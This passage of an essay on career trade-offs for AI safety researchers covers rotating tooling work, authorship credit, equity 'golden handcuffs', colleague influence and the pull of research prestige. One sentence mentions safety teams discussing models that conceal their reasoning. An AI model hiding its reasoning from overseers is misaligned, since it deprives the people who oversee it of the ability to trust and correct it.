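The experiments don't show how large this problem is in AI labs. The players were students who risked less than a dollar, and all of them could press a button equally well. In a lab, people differ in how well they do the work, so dividing it unequally may be efficient. A manager also knows who did what and can reward it. And a tooling engineer builds a career on tooling, so the incentive to wait for somebody else applies mainly to researchers whose employers judge them on research. But a student who volunteered still earned more than if nobody had, whereas a researcher who gives up a year may lose by volunteering whatever her colleagues do.

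### Rotation, credit and fixed terms

Babcock and colleagues suggest that when people have similar skills, an organisation should rotate tasks among them or pick someone at random instead of asking for volunteers. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* recommends assigning unpopular tasks and recognising them in annual performance reviews.

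Taking turns lowers the team's output when skills differ. If Ana and Ben each spend every other year in tooling, the team produces 14 units in Ana's tooling years and 12 in Ben's, an average of 13. If Ana stayed in tooling, the team would produce 14 every year. The manager could reasonably accept the loss to be fair to Ana, or he could keep her in tooling and make sure the work counts towards her promotion. Anthropic's Safeguards Labs team, whose members switch tasks as projects require, comes close to rotation.

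Shared authorship gives a tool builder some credit that carries over to other jobs, which internal software doesn't. The team could agree in advance to list anyone whose software made an experiment possible as an author, and to include a note in the paper on what each person did. Without the note, an outside reader can't tell whether the eighth of twelve authors built the whole system or fixed one bug.

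A fixed term in a supporting role helps a researcher return to research only if someone else will maintain the software and she has a research project to go back to.

A lab can avoid much of the difficulty by hiring people who want the work, such as engineers, for whom building tools is progress in their own profession. Google DeepMind's safety team does this with its small engineering group, which Nanda thinks has been extremely useful. He reports that the group's leader, Vikrant Varma, welcomes fast engineers even if they know nothing about research.

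### Pay, colleagues and the year that becomes three

Some people stay in a job longer than they think they should because leaving would cost them so much money. 80,000 Hours warns of these "golden handcuffs" at frontier labs, which often structure pay to reward employees for staying, at least in the first few years.

The money can also encourage a researcher to change jobs within the company instead of leaving. Suppose she will receive $300,000 in shares if she stays another eight months. She would lose all of it if she left now for a non-profit, but not if she moved to tooling or the product. The shares have no bearing on which job does the most good, but they make moving within the company look like a sensible compromise, so a researcher who has come to doubt the company may take another job there when she should be looking elsewhere.

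A lab can limit what employees do after they leave, too. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. The company ended the practice after a public outcry. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a lab.

Colleagues have a slower influence. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted thought that lab employees' views might drift towards those of the people around them. 80,000 Hours doesn't expect a complete reversal, since the leading labs take the risks at least somewhat seriously, and it accepts that colleagues may change someone's mind with good arguments. But an employee can't easily tell whether she was persuaded by an argument or just absorbed her colleagues' view. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it takes him active effort to hold a view very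 different from his colleagues'. He advised people who find this as hard as he does, or harder, not to join a lab that cares little about safety.

The product job probably carries more of this risk than the tooling job. A researcher who took the tooling job would be on the safety team and would still hear every week about models that conceal their reasoning. In the product job, most of her conversations would be about customers, and her colleagues would judge her by sales.

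A temporary job can become permanent without anyone deciding it should. After a year of rebuilding the software, the researcher may be the only person who understands it, and someone else may have her old project. Her manager has also learned that she says yes, and the experiments on volunteering suggest that people ask whoever they expect to agree. He may ask for another six months, and each extension will seem small compared with the time she has already spent.

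80,000 Hours proposes three safeguards for people who work at frontier labs. The first is to stay in touch with people elsewhere who worry about AI, and to keep some friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. It suggests that a researcher or engineer spend part of her working time with a group focused on safety, which would suit someone on loan to a product team. The second is to pay attention to what her work leads to, and to act if her role changes and no longer has the effect she wanted. It advises her to be selective about what she objects to, because complaining about everything could reduce her influence. The third is to be financially and psychologically ready to quit, and to keep checking that she still could.

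In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky also values being ready to switch to more useful work, but admits that this is hard. It takes savings, mental preparation and enough contacts in the new field to avoid being lost there. A researcher whose household budget depends on a lab salary may be unable to afford a switch to work she thinks is more useful.

### Preferring research and calling it impact

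Many researchers love research, which gives them a reason to stay in it regardless of how useful it is. An economist tested how much scientists value research by looking at the job offers that biologists received as they finished their postdocs. Only some of the employers would let them pursue and publish their own research.

Many biologists had several job offers at once, so the economist compared the offers that each person received. Differences between those offers couldn't come from differences in ability. Average salaries would have been misleading because the best biologists might receive both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide any pay they gave up for the freedom. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. This result held when he left out universities, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. He concluded that scientists accept lower pay in order to do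 science.

The finding fits less well with a second explanation, that employers allow publishing because it gives them earlier access to useful discoveries. They could then share the profits with their staff, which would tend to raise pay, so the preference for research seems to have been strong enough to outweigh this effect.

AI researchers probably share this preference, but it isn't clear that research roles at AI labs also pay less. Anthropic offers the same pay for Alignment Science and one tooling post, perhaps because labs compete hard for researchers or because the tooling post includes research. The biologists' choice of job also affected whether they could publish, whereas a researcher at an AI lab may be unable to publish some of her work in any case.

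If people will accept less money to do research, they may also, without noticing, accept doing less good. Research brings status and puts the researcher's name on the results, while few outsiders hear who fixed the software. The researcher could test herself by imagining that her name would appear on every paper that uses the new software, and that her own research would be published anonymously. If she would then rather build the software, she has been counting prestige as part of her impact.

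Wanting to do research is still a legitimate reason to do it, and people often work better at what they enjoy. But it should count in the comparison as a personal preference. If Ana knows that the team would produce 14 units a year with her in tooling and 12 with her in research, then by staying in research she gives up 2 units a year of the team's output for work she likes. She may decide that this is a fair trade, but she can't also claim that she does the most good in research.
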